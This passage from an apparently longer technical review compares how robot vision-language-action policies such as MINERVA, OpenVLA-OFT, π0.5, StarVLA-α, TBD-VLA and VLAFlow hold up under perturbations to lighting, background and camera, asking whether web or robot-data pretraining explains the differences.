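| X-VLA | 98.1 | 88.2 | 96.0 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 75.7 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 65.8 | 83.9 | 88.1 |
| ABot-M0 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 91.6 | 60.4 | 67.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 86.4 |

The original OpenVLA was pretrained on web data and about a million robot episodes, yet it scores 8.1% on light, barely more than MINERVA. The lack of a wrist camera can't fully explain this. Fei and colleagues cite it as the cause of such failures, since OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA use only the third-person view, but when they fine-tuned OpenVLA's weights with the OpenVLA-OFT recipe and no wrist camera, the resulting policy scored 76.8% on light. That policy shares the original's pretrained weights and single view but differs in how it produces actions and in its fine-tuning.

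So this pretraining is not enough to make a policy robust to changes in lighting. It may still be necessary, but help only with a good fine-tuning recipe. OpenVLA also fails a quarter of the unperturbed episodes, and a small disturbance may be enough to make a policy fail when it is already close to failing.

Even π0.5's tolerance for new lighting varies between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues built RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies similar perturbations to simulated tasks for a two-armed robot with three cameras. After fine-tuning on 27,500 demonstrations of those tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 78.4% of clean trials and 49.6% of trials with new lighting. It kept 63% of its clean success rate under new lighting, compared with 100% on LIBERO-Plus, and 35% from new starting states, compared with 80%. X-VLA had a lower clean success rate on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus (65.6%) but succeeded in 63.1% of trials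 with new lighting.

If π0.5's pretraining had made it invariant to lighting in general, changing the robot and tasks should not have mattered so much. But the lighting changes may differ in severity between the benchmarks, and nobody has run a small from-scratch policy on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, so it is unknown how much such a policy's performance would drop.

### A matched test with a second small policy

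Sampling differences are less of a concern in LIBERO-CTRL, a benchmark built to give every policy exactly the same trials (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026, *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*). For each of the 40 LIBERO tasks, Sawada and Kasahara drew 10 starting scenes and paired each with a fixed set of perturbations, giving 400 matched configurations. The perturbations cover six axes: camera, lighting, the robot's starting pose, image corruption, actuation (the arm doesn't move quite as commanded) and language. Each configuration runs once under each axis alone and once under all six together, at each of three severities. With 2,000 clean episodes, the total is 10,400 episodes per policy.

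Severity has an explicit scale on every axis except language. Sawada and Kasahara divide each change Δp_i by a fixed unit σ_i for that parameter and define severity as the length of the resulting vector, r = √(Σ(Δp_i/σ_i)²), with r equal to 2, 4 or 8. At r = 8, a perturbation that only swings the camera sideways swings it by 28°, and one that only changes the brightness changes it by a factor of four. The units for camera and lighting come from chosen physical ranges, so equal values of r on two axes don't mean equal difficulty.

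The main comparison includes five VLAs (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, VLA-JEPA and the 450-million-parameter SmolVLA) and PredVLA, which has only 0.68 million trained parameters. MINERVA is a separate control because the language perturbation doesn't apply to it. Its success rate without perturbations was 93.9% in this test, slightly below the 95.75% published for that version.

PredVLA (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) is small, but only its controller is trained from scratch. The controller's inputs come from an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet and a pretrained sentence encoder, whose weights both stay frozen during training. The controller constantly predicts the next image features and joint readings, and corrects its internal state based on the prediction errors.

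The controller's design strongly affects success on unperturbed tasks. PredVLA solved 86.9% of episodes on the three short LIBERO suites. With the same frozen encoders and demonstrations, and a similar number of trained parameters, an ordinary Transformer solved about 23% and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, about 12%. A difference in performance between a small policy and a VLA could therefore be due in large part to architecture, even if both used identical pretrained encoders.

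In LIBERO-CTRL, every policy's robustness varies widely by type of perturbation. UniVLA drops to 3.8% at the highest camera severity but keeps 88.8% at the highest lighting severity. Its pattern on LIBERO-Plus was roughly the same, although its lighting score there was only 69.0%. PredVLA holds up comparatively well on several of the physical axes but collapses when the instruction changes. With all six perturbations combined at the mildest severity, it succeeds in 1.2% of configurations, whereas VLA-JEPA succeeds in 87%. PredVLA's pretrained sentence encoder evidently did not protect it from rewording, because the controller was trained on a small set of fixed sentences and a paraphrase produces an input that was not in its training data.

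Single-axis scores are a poor predictor of individual outcomes under combined perturbations. At the middle severity, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under every single perturbation but failed under all six together in 13.5% of configurations. In another 13.75%, it failed under at least one single perturbation but succeeded under the combination. These two groups nearly cancel out, so judging by the overall success rate alone, combining perturbations would seem to have had no effect.

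Some of this reshuffling may be ordinary variation between runs. π0.5, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA generate actions partly at random, so the same configuration can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Sawada and Kasahara repeated all the perturbed episodes for these three policies with a new random seed, and the two rates changed by less than three points. But pure chance would also produce stable rates, so a better check would be how often the same configuration has the same outcome twice.

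Sawada and Kasahara warn against treating differences between the policies' results as evidence about mechanisms, because the policies differ in architecture, pretraining, data and action generation. Their matched trials keep chance differences in the scenes each policy faced from affecting the comparison, but can't separate the effects of these four factors.

### Small policies on frozen pretrained encoders

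A policy with pretrained vision but no pretraining on robot data falls between MINERVA and a VLA. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained two such policies on LIBERO. OTTER, an existing design, passes text-matched image features from a frozen CLIP-style model to a small transformer. Their own design, w²VLA, adds about 56 million trained parameters to two frozen models, the image encoder DINOv3 and the CLIP-style model MetaCLIP2. Its policy receives separate signals for where the relevant objects are and what to do with them.

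Success is again in percent, with retention in brackets.

| | OTTER with CLIP | OTTER with MetaCLIP2 | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.2 | 77.2 | 88.6 |
| Light | 66.5 (93) | 70.8 (92) | 87.0 (98) |
| Background | 65.7 (92) | 68.6 (89) | 87.5 (99) |
| Camera | 43.2 (61) | 49.1 (64) | 9.8 (11) |
| Robot starting state | 47.6 (67) | 47.6 (62) | 59.9 (68) |
| Sensor noise | 63.8 (90) | 60.4 (78) | 88.1 (99) |
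| Object layout | 53.8 (76) | 52.3 (68) | 67.3 (76) |
| Language | 15.0 (21) | 20.6 (27) | 88.6 (100) |

The w²VLA scores substantially overstate the policy's robustness. LIBERO's objects are crude (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box), and MetaCLIP2 could not find them. Across the ten Object tasks, the peak of its location map never fell on the target in 3,775 steps. Tsagkas and colleagues therefore gave the policy the true object outlines from the simulator, in both training and testing. Changes in light or blur can't disturb those outlines, which explains some of w²VLA's stability when appearance changes. Tsagkas and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound, not the performance of a deployable system. The perfect language score is also built in, because a planner converts each rewording into the same command before the policy receives it.

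Even with perfect outlines, w²VLA scores only 9.8% when the camera moves, because it learned to map image positions to arm movements from only one viewpoint. OTTER keeps over 60% of its unperturbed success rate when the camera moves.

Both w²VLA and OTTER can use MetaCLIP2, so Tsagkas and colleagues conclude that w²VLA is more robust because of how it routes information from the pretrained model. But w²VLA also had the simulator's outlines and a second image encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routing.

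OTTER is more useful for judging the effect of pretraining because it had no help from the simulator. Its success rate without perturbations is at least 20 points lower than that of MINERVA's 4.89-million-parameter network, but under new lighting it is about 60 points higher. By the first measure, OTTER fits the training scenes much worse, so a better fit can't explain its lead under new lighting. Robot-data pretraining can't explain it either, since OTTER's trained part learned only from LIBERO demonstrations. The obvious candidate is the frozen image encoder, although OTTER is also much larger than MINERVA's network, with 45 to 67 million trained parameters excluding the encoder.

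OTTER and PredVLA both mostly fail when a sentence is reworded. Both have a frozen text encoder and a small controller trained on few sentences.

### Other explanations for the gap

Differences in test software can't explain MINERVA's failures when the lighting or background changes. The language variants in LIBERO-Plus look identical to the original scenes, and Sendai and colleagues converted each reworded instruction to its original task number. MINERVA's 96.7% to 99.2% success on these variants is therefore a second measurement of clean success, made inside LIBERO-Plus, and it agrees with the first. MINERVA depends on getting the right task number, since rotating the task numbers within each suite cut success to 6.5%.

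Wrist cameras don't explain the gap either. MINERVA has one and still fails in new light, while OpenVLA-OFT without one scores 76.8% on light and 93.6% on background. On tests with a moved camera, however, removing the wrist view lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score from 56.4% to 10.4%. MINERVA scores 34.6% on these tests, so OpenVLA-OFT does better only when both policies have the wrist view.

MINERVA learns all 40 tasks in one network, while the standard OpenVLA-OFT has a separate fine-tuned copy for each suite, which might have given it an advantage. That advantage appears small for light and background perturbations, since the OpenVLA-OFT version trained on all suites together scores 92.7% on light and 91.0% on background.

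Colour augmentation is harder to rule out. Many developers of vision systems randomly alter the brightness, contrast and colour of training images to make the network tolerate such changes. MINERVA's training uses random crops but no colour changes, and Sendai and colleagues suggest adding them as a possible fix. If the VLAs were trained with colour changes, during fine-tuning or earlier, part of their lead under altered lighting could come from that rather than from pretrained features. Fei and colleagues describe the architecture and training data of each VLA they tested, but not its image augmentation. Fine-tuning on altered scenes raised OpenVLA-OFT's camera score by 37 points, so changes to the training images can have effects of this size.

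Augmentation would explain the light result better than the background result, because randomly brightening or tinting a whole picture resembles a change of lamp but doesn't change a wall from paint to brick. Pretrained policies lead by as much on the background axis as on the light axis, which favours pretrained features as the explanation for the background result. OTTER is some evidence that pretrained features help on the light axis too, because it keeps over 90% of its clean success under changed lighting and Tsagkas and colleagues mention no colour augmentation in its training recipe.

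A direct test would be quick, because a MINERVA network trains in about two hours. Researchers could use Sendai and colleagues' released code to check whether a network trained from scratch with colour augmentation still fails in new light. If its success rate reached about 80%, the lighting results would no longer count as evidence for pretraining.

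## Starting from a vision-language model or from random weights

To isolate the effect of web pretraining, researchers train the same policy twice on the same demonstrations, starting once from a pretrained VLM and once from random weights. This avoids the differences in size and architecture that complicate comparing MINERVA with π0.5. The pretrained copy scores higher in every such comparison, typically by more than 20 points. Its lead grows only slightly when the scene changes, at least on benchmarks whose training data is already varied.

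### The older dispute over image encoders

Before VLAs, roboticists argued about pretraining the image encoder alone. Some used features from networks trained on internet photos or videos of people, and others trained the encoder on the robot's own data. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues re-examined training from scratch in 2023, and Burns, Witzel and colleagues asked which pretrained encoders make manipulation robust. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* that the benefit of pretrained features in this earlier work varied substantially across tasks and test settings.

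Those results are hard to apply to VLAs. Chen and colleagues point out that most of the older studies froze the encoder and attached a small policy to it, often for a single task. VLA developers usually keep training the encoder on robot data, and one network learns many tasks. So the open question now is which weights to start from.

### Gains in matched and varied scenes

*StarVLA-α* describes a deliberately simple VLA that adds a small action head to the VLM Qwen3-VL and uses no robot-data pretraining. In its initialisation test, one network is trained jointly on LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa (household tasks for a simulated humanoid). The backbone starts from either random weights or one of four VLMs, and the rest of the training recipe stays the same. The last column gives the gain of Qwen3-VL over random weights, in points.

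| | Random | Florence-2 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 77.5 | 93.2 | 95.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 20.3 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 24.8 | 53.4 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 45.4 |
| SimplerEnv, visual matching | 52.8 | 65.7 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 26.5 |
| SimplerEnv, variant aggregation | 45.4 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 28.4 |
| RoboTwin, clean | 65.6 | 77.8 | 87.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 23.1 |
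| RoboTwin, randomised | 59.8 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 28.0 |
| RoboCasa | 28.8 | 39.2 | 53.6 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 28.5 |

Two of these benchmarks have a matched and a varied version. SimplerEnv takes policies trained on recordings of real robots and tests them in simulated copies of the real scenes. Its visual matching version makes the simulated images look as much like the real ones as possible, and its variant aggregation version averages results over scenes with different backgrounds, lighting and table textures. RoboTwin's randomised version changes the clutter, background, lighting and table height.

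If pretraining gives invariance, the gain should be larger in the varied scenes. It is, but not by much: 28.4 points against 26.5 on SimplerEnv, and 28.0 against 23.1 on RoboTwin. The other three VLMs also gain more in the varied scenes, by 1.0 to 7.1 points. But every comparison uses the same random-weights run, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If that run happened to do badly in the varied scenes, all these differences are too large.

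Part of the difference also comes from measuring gains in percentage points, because a policy that already succeeds 89% of the time in clean scenes has little room to improve. On the log-odds scale that Taori and colleagues used for image classifiers, starting from Qwen3-VL multiplies the odds of success by 3.4 in both versions of SimplerEnv, and by 4.1 (clean) and 4.8 (randomised) on RoboTwin. If pretraining had raised the odds by the same factor in matched and varied scenes, the Qwen3-VL policy would have scored 74.0% on variant aggregation and 86.0% on randomised RoboTwin. It scored 73.8% and 87.8%. For the other VLMs, the same calculation gives differences between −0.8 and 5.9 points, the largest for Florence-2, the weakest of the four.

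This is only a rough estimate of effective robustness, because it assumes that the line through from-scratch policies has a slope of one, which can't be checked with a single from-scratch policy. The SimplerEnv scores are also unstable. *StarVLA-α* lists 79.3% and 73.8% for the Qwen3-VL policy in this comparison but 74.3% and 69.8% for what appears to be the same model in its main results. The lower pair leads to the same conclusion, with an excess of about 1.5 points on variant aggregation.

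A more serious problem is that the varied scenes were not very new to the policy. RoboTwin's training data contained 500 randomised demonstrations per task and only 50 clean ones, so even the copy trained from random weights could learn to tolerate changes of lighting and background. On SimplerEnv, visual matching already involves a shift from real images to simulated ones. The test therefore shows that pretraining adds little robustness when the training data is varied, which LIBERO's is not.

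The random-weights copy also understates what training from scratch can achieve. It solves 77.5% of LIBERO episodes, whereas MINERVA's 0.54-million-parameter network reaches 95.1% without pretraining. The joint training set's more than 50,000 demonstrations may be too few to train billions of parameters from random weights, especially with a recipe designed around pretrained backbones. The copy also had to learn three other benchmarks at the same time, unlike MINERVA. Some of the 20-point gain on LIBERO probably reflects these disadvantages. Pretraining seems to make a very large network easier to train, but small networks can solve LIBERO's tasks without it.

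### Results in an unseen scene

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of comparison with three VLMs. They added a small action head to each VLM, which increased the parameter count by less than 1%, and fine-tuned all the weights. The policies received a single camera image and no joint readings. In one benchmark, CALVIN ABC-D, they trained each policy in three simulated scenes and tested it in a fourth, which differs mainly in the colours of the objects and surroundings. The policy receives five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes before failing. The other benchmark is the WidowX part of SimplerEnv, scored by success rate in percent.

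| | CALVIN, pretrained | CALVIN, random | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.00 | 15.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.75 | 18.20 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.25 | 14.50 |

The CALVIN score exaggerates differences in per-task success because one failure ends the sequence. If every task had the same independent chance of success, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy would succeed at about 91% of tasks with pretraining and 60% without it. That is still a large gap, and it appears for all three VLMs.

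*VLM4VLA* concludes that VLM pretraining is fundamental to generalisation, but its results don't establish this. It reports no from-scratch score in the scenes the policies trained on, so the from-scratch policies may have failed in the new scene because they had learned the tasks badly. The study also tried different learning rates only on pretrained models and reused those models' hyperparameters for the from-scratch runs, so the from-scratch models may have been undertrained.

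*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares pretrained and from-scratch policies using Qwen3-VL-4B. On LIBERO's Long suite, tested in the training scenes, the pretrained policy scored 92.4% and the from-scratch one 66.6%. On SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks, where the scenes differ from those in training, the scores were 45.8% and 19.4%. Pretraining added about 26 points in both cases. The comparison is loose because the tasks also differ, but it gives no sign that pretraining helps more when the scene changes.

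Lin and colleagues repeated the test with a larger, diffusion-based action head. The from-scratch policy improved by 9.5 points on SimplerEnv and the pretrained one by 4.7. On RoboCasa, the gap between them shrank from 29 to 22 points. A better action head can evidently make up for some of the missing pretraining.

### Stronger VLMs and robustness

If knowledge from the web makes policies robust, VLMs with more of it should make better policies. *VLM4VLA* tested this by comparing nine VLMs' average scores on question-answering benchmarks with their success as robot policies. The correlation was 0.84 on CALVIN, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO's Long suite. With nine models, only the CALVIN correlation differs reliably from zero. KosMos-2, the smallest of the nine at 1.7 billion parameters, had the best SimplerEnv score and the worst CALVIN score.

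The high correlation on CALVIN, the benchmark with the unseen scene, mostly reflects the gap between the Qwen models and the other three. Among the Qwen models, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL slightly outscored the 30-billion one (4.14 against 4.08). Zhang and colleagues also had to estimate the non-Qwen models' general ability from a few specialised tests and then lowered those estimates, so the exact correlation depends on their judgement.

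Giving a VLM extra robot-related training before turning it into a policy also had mixed results. *VLM4VLA* tested seven VLMs with extra training on skills such as pointing or estimating distances, and all did slightly worse on CALVIN than the original VLMs. Lin and colleagues tried seven kinds of extra training and found gains of 0.6 to 4.0 points on LIBERO's Long suite, which persisted on the suite's LIBERO-Plus version. But with the same action head, all seven lowered success on SimplerEnv.

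In *VLANeXt Family*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about stronger VLMs. They tried different backbones in a single VLA design, fine-tuned each version directly on LIBERO's Spatial suite, and tested it on the Spatial part of LIBERO-Plus. At this stage the policies had only a third-person camera, which lowers their scores under camera and noise perturbations.

| Backbone | Clean | Light | Background | Camera | Starting state | Noise | Layout | Language | All variants |
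|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 69.8 | 22.9 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 17.1 | 2.8 | 24.9 | 32.1 | 18.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2 with SigLIP2 | 80.0 | 46.9 | 57.8 | 7.2 | 34.6 | 11.1 | 77.4 | 79.2 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.0 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 9.6 | 42.0 | 27.9 | 83.6 | 74.6 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.8 | 89.0 | 81.0 | 12.2 | 66.0 | 29.9 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 64.8 |

Retention under new lighting rises from 33% with PaliGemma to 93% with Qwen3-VL-4B. Wu and colleagues suggest that their larger policy module makes better use of a strong VLM than a lightweight head does. This may be why *VLM4VLA*, which uses a very small head, found no such trend on two of its three benchmarks.

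Clean success rises in the same order, however, so the better backbones may just fit the tasks better. Lighting scores can also change a lot without any change of backbone. Wu and colleagues started from the same pretrained LLaMA backbone but replaced flow matching with DDIM, a related way of refining random numbers into actions. Clean success stayed at 80.0%, but success rose from 46.9% to 70.5% under new lighting and from 34.6% to 52.6% with new starting states. A 24-point difference between two VLAs under new lighting therefore needn't come from their pretraining, and some of it may even be variation between training runs.

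The second row of the table is also odd because LLaMA combined with SigLIP2 did better on every axis than PaliGemma, a complete VLM of about the same size. LLaMA learned from text, SigLIP2 is an image encoder trained separately, and nobody had trained the two together to answer questions about pictures before the robot fine-tuning.

### The image encoder

*VLM4VLA* also examined which part of the VLM matters most for control. Freezing the image encoder during fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's CALVIN score from 3.86 to 2.86 and its SimplerEnv success from 48.0% to 24.0%. With its encoder frozen, PaliGemma fell to 0.50 on CALVIN, less than half its score when trained from random weights. Freezing the word embeddings, the table that turns words into vectors, barely changed the results.

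Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is vision and not language. The claim about vision is well supported, but the claim about language rests on a narrow test of the word embeddings, which are only the input layer of the language component. A few short robot instructions are unlikely to require new word vectors, and the experiment provides little evidence about the billions of parameters that process those vectors.

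One explanation for the drop is that VLMs are trained on few simulated images. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added a training stage before building policies from Qwen3-VL-4B. In this stage, the model learned to predict robot actions from real photographs in BridgeV2, a collection of WidowX demonstrations. With the image encoder frozen during policy training, success on SimplerEnv was 27.6% without the extra stage, 28.0% with the encoder also frozen in the extra stage, and 45.7% with the encoder updated in that stage. Since the extra stage used no simulated images, they argue that the encoder's original features suit answering questions better than controlling an arm. That seems right, although the final policies were also trained on BridgeV2, so the updated encoder had in effect already received part of its fine-tuning. When the encoder was trainable throughout, the extra stage added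 3.1 points, or three episodes out of 96.

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining the image encoder in CoRP, a much smaller policy with 48.9 million parameters and no VLM. CoRP combines an image encoder, a tiny pretrained text encoder and a flow-matching action head. The image encoder was either ResNet-34, a convolutional network, or ViT-S/14, a transformer of nearly equal size that divides the image into small patches. They started each encoder from either random or pretrained weights, then trained the whole policy on LIBERO. The ResNet's pretrained weights came from classifying labelled ImageNet photos, and the ViT's came from DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled photos.

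| Encoder | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, random | 91.2 | 97.8 | 72.8 | 66.6 | 82.1 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 85.4 | 98.8 | 37.0 | 76.8 | 74.5 |
| ViT, random | 84.4 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 46.4 | 78.1 |
| ViT, DINOv2 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 97.0 |

Compared with random initialization, DINOv2 weights raised the ViT's clean success by 19 points, while ImageNet weights lowered the ResNet's by almost 8. The ResNet's drop comes mainly from the Goal suite. On the other three suites, the pretrained ResNet averages 87.0% and the randomly initialized one 85.2%. Each encoder was trained only once, and an unlucky seed can sharply lower success on a single suite, so the drop on Goal may not recur.

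Chen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to predict the demonstrated actions from each policy's visual features. Pretraining raised the share of variance these predictions explained from 54% to 73% for the ResNet and from 59% to 81% for the ViT. So the ImageNet weights added information about the movement, but the policy somehow failed to turn it into success on Goal.

The experiment shows that pretraining on images alone can bring a small policy up to π0.5's success rate on unperturbed tasks. But the pretrained features needed further training. With the DINOv2 encoder frozen, success fell to 77.2%, about the level of a randomly initialised ViT. The experiment also doesn't show whether DINOv2's training method is responsible for the ViT's gain. The natural control would be a ViT pretrained on labelled ImageNet photos, but Chen and colleagues leave that test for later.

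All of these LIBERO scores come from the training scenes. As evidence of robustness, Chen and colleagues cite RoboTwin, where CoRP loses only 2.4 points between clean and randomised scenes (75.8% to 73.4%), while ACT falls from 29.7% to 1.7% and Diffusion Policy from 28.0% to 0.6%. They call this an early sign that the visual representation drives robustness. The comparison is probably unfair, because CoRP was trained on 25,000 randomised demonstrations, while ACT and Diffusion Policy, whose scores come from earlier work, may have been trained only on clean scenes. The same table gives π0 a clean score of 46.4%, which matches the figure that *StarVLA-α* lists for π0 trained only on clean scenes. If ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained the same way, their drops reflect their training data more than their encoders.

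### Web pretraining on LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO lacks visual variety, so LIBERO-Plus is a better test of invariance. *StarVLA-α* reports LIBERO-Plus scores for a policy fine-tuned only on LIBERO. Because this policy had web pretraining but no robot-data pretraining, it is a useful comparison for MINERVA's larger network. The two have nearly the same success rate without perturbations.

| | StarVLA-α | MINERVA 4.89M | Difference |
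|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.9 | 97.2 | 0.7 |
| Light | 95.8 | 6.5 | 89.3 |
| Background | 94.6 | 7.0 | 87.6 |
| Camera | 48.7 | 34.6 | 14.1 |
| Robot starting state | 63.4 | 63.5 | −0.1 |
| Sensor noise | 75.0 | 73.8 | 1.2 |
| Object layout | 80.2 | 78.7 | 1.5 |

The VLA's advantage is almost entirely in handling changes in lighting and background. For changes in starting state, noise and layout, the differences between the policies are within sampling error. A better fit to the training scenes can hardly explain this pattern, or OpenVLA-OFT's lead over MINERVA. StarVLA-α also shows that a VLA can do this well in new lighting without any pretraining on robot data.

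Web pretraining and varied demonstrations may be partial substitutes, which would reconcile this comparison with the small extra gains on SimplerEnv and RoboTwin. A network trained on many backgrounds can learn to ignore them even if it starts from random weights. If the network trains only on LIBERO, that tolerance has to come from elsewhere, and web pretraining is the obvious source.

However, StarVLA-α and MINERVA differ in more than their pretraining. *StarVLA-α* gives no LIBERO-Plus score for its random-weights copy, and Wu and colleagues used only pretrained backbones. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) varies initialisation on LIBERO-Plus, but only in the action head. Copying layers of the language model into the action head raised success from 72.7% to 79.8%, and every run used a pretrained backbone.

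The missing experiment is to fine-tune the same VLA on LIBERO from random and from pretrained weights, with identical augmentation, and report LIBERO-Plus results separately for each type of perturbation. Because the randomly initialized model would have lower success on unperturbed tasks, the pretrained model should also be trained on fewer demonstrations until their success rates on those tasks match. If web pretraining makes StarVLA-α robust, the randomly initialized model should fail under new lighting and backgrounds, as MINERVA does, but hold up about as well as the pretrained model when the arm's starting position changes.

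## Adding robot demonstrations to the pretraining

StarVLA-α handles new lighting and backgrounds without any pretraining on robot data, so it isn't obvious what that pretraining adds. Two groups measured this in 2026 by fine-tuning the same VLM on LIBERO with and without first training it on a large mixed collection of robot demonstrations. The robot data raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 9 to 17 points. Very little of that gain came from the light and background axes, where the policies already did well without the robot data. The two groups' results disagree on several other axes.

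### TBD-VLA

*TBD-VLA* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2026) is a policy with no separate action head. Its backbone, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, outputs the motor commands itself. The range of each command is divided into 512 bins, and the model has one new token per bin. The model fills in the commands for four time steps at once, then the next four, up to a chunk of 16 steps. The arm's state enters the same way, as tokens in the prompt.

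The pretraining data contained 160,268 episodes from five kinds of robot. A third came from DROID, a dataset that people recorded in homes and offices with a Franka arm, the arm that LIBERO simulates. Pretraining on these episodes took about 1,600 GPU hours, compared with about 120 for fine-tuning on LIBERO.

| LIBERO-Plus axis | Without robot data | With robot data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 89.4 | 95.8 | +6.4 |
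| Background | 88.8 | 88.8 | −0.1 |
| Camera | 29.4 | 87.8 | +58.4 |
| Robot starting state | 62.9 | 60.4 | −2.5 |
| Sensor noise | 61.7 | 89.9 | +28.3 |
| Object layout | 79.0 | 84.4 | +5.4 |
| Language | 52.1 | 77.4 | +25.2 |
| Average of the axes | 66.2 | 83.5 | +17.3 |

The camera score almost tripled. The drop on starting state is small enough to be due to chance. The background score did not change on average, but success rose by 14 points on the Goal suite and fell by 7 to 8 points on Object and Long.

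Lee and colleagues report 97.7% clean success for the copy pretrained on robot data but give no figure for the copy without it, which may simply have learned the tasks less well. On Spatial and Object, however, both copies solve 98 to 100% of the variants with new lighting. New lighting is unlikely to make a task easier, so both copies must also solve nearly all the clean episodes in those suites. Yet when the camera moves, robot data raises success from 31.6% to 99.2% on Spatial and from 43.4% to 93.7% on Object. Weaker learning can't explain gaps of 50 points or more between policies with nearly the same clean success. On Goal, the copy without robot data does worse on every axis except starting state, so weaker learning may partly explain its lower scores there.

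The pretraining data includes several camera views, so this tolerance could still reflect coverage rather than invariance. A test on a real Franka arm suggests the tolerance has limits. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained TBD-VLA and a version of π0.5 already trained on DROID, using 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks. They then replaced the fixed camera with one further to the left, added a grey table cover and a spotlight, or reworded the instruction. The table gives successes out of 20.

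| Task | Policy | Training conditions | Moved camera | New background and light | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put dolls in a basket | π0.5 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| | TBD-VLA | 17 | 12 | 14 | 6 |
| Put bread in a toaster | π0.5 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| | TBD-VLA | 19 | 19 | 18 | 12 |
| Move liquid with a dropper | π0.5 | 16 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| | TBD-VLA | 16 | 0 | 16 | 12 |

With the camera moved, π0.5 fell to 0 of 20 on two tasks it had mostly solved before, and TBD-VLA failed completely on one of them. Both policies were pretrained on robot data, so this test can't measure what that pretraining contributes, but it shows that the pretraining doesn't guarantee tolerance for a new viewpoint. Both policies could still drop a doll into a basket, perhaps because that task allows some error in position. For the dropper task, Lee and colleagues suggest that similar tasks were too rare in the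 pretraining data.

### VLAFlow

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) report clean success both with and without robot-data pretraining. Their VLAFlow policies share one architecture, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with a flow-matching action head, and differ only in training. The pretraining collection holds about 5,000 hours of robot data. About 1,365 hours come from Open X-Embodiment, including DROID, and 3,512 from an augmented version of Open X-Embodiment meant to cover more robot types. The remaining 141 hours come from RoboCOIN, a dataset of two-armed robot data.

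Xia and colleagues pretrained one copy of the model on the robot data by updating all its weights. In a second copy, they froze the VLM and trained only the action head on that data. They did not pretrain a third copy on robot data. They then fine-tuned each copy on LIBERO for up to 100,000 steps.

| | No robot data | Robot data, all weights trained | Robot data, VLM frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.0 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
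| Light | 88.0 | 91.5 | 94.7 |
| Background | 94.4 | 93.2 | 96.3 |
| Camera | 26.1 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Robot starting state | 32.0 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Sensor noise | 58.3 | 57.4 | 81.9 |
| Object layout | 70.3 | 86.7 | 78.0 |
| Language | 71.0 | 75.4 | 86.6 |
| All LIBERO-Plus variants | 59.9 | 68.8 | 74.9 |

The copy trained without robot data and the copy with all weights trained differ by ten clean episodes out of 2,000, which could easily be chance, but by nine points on LIBERO-Plus. This is evidence against the idea that robot data only helps the policy fit the training scenes better. If that were so, the two copies would also score about the same under perturbation.

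Even if the half-point difference in clean success is real, it probably can't account for the whole gain. Assuming a slope of one on the log-odds scale, as before, the difference would raise LIBERO-Plus success from 59.9% to about 64%, which is roughly half the observed gain. For the copy with the frozen VLM, the same calculation predicts a gain of less than 2 points, but the actual gain was 15 points.

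Training all the weights raised success by 26 points from new starting states and by 16 points with a moved camera, but didn't raise it with added noise or a changed background. This uneven pattern is also evidence against a better fit as the explanation, since a better fit should help under nearly every perturbation. Firmer grasps are a poor explanation too, since they should also have helped under blur. However, Xia and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

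Freezing the VLM made the most difference under sensor noise, where it preserved tolerance that was lost when all the weights were trained. The two methods gave almost the same result under changes to the camera and starting state, so for those changes it seems to be enough to train only the action head on robot data.

VLAFlow includes a second matched pair of policies, which also learn to predict the features of a video frame eight steps ahead. In this pair, robot data raised LIBERO-Plus success from 66.1% to 72.6% and clean success from 97.4% to 98.5%. The starting-state score again rose by about 25 points (48.7% to 73.8%). The layout score rose by 11 points, and the noise score fell by 10. The starting-state gain therefore doesn't depend on a single training run.

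### The disagreement about starting states

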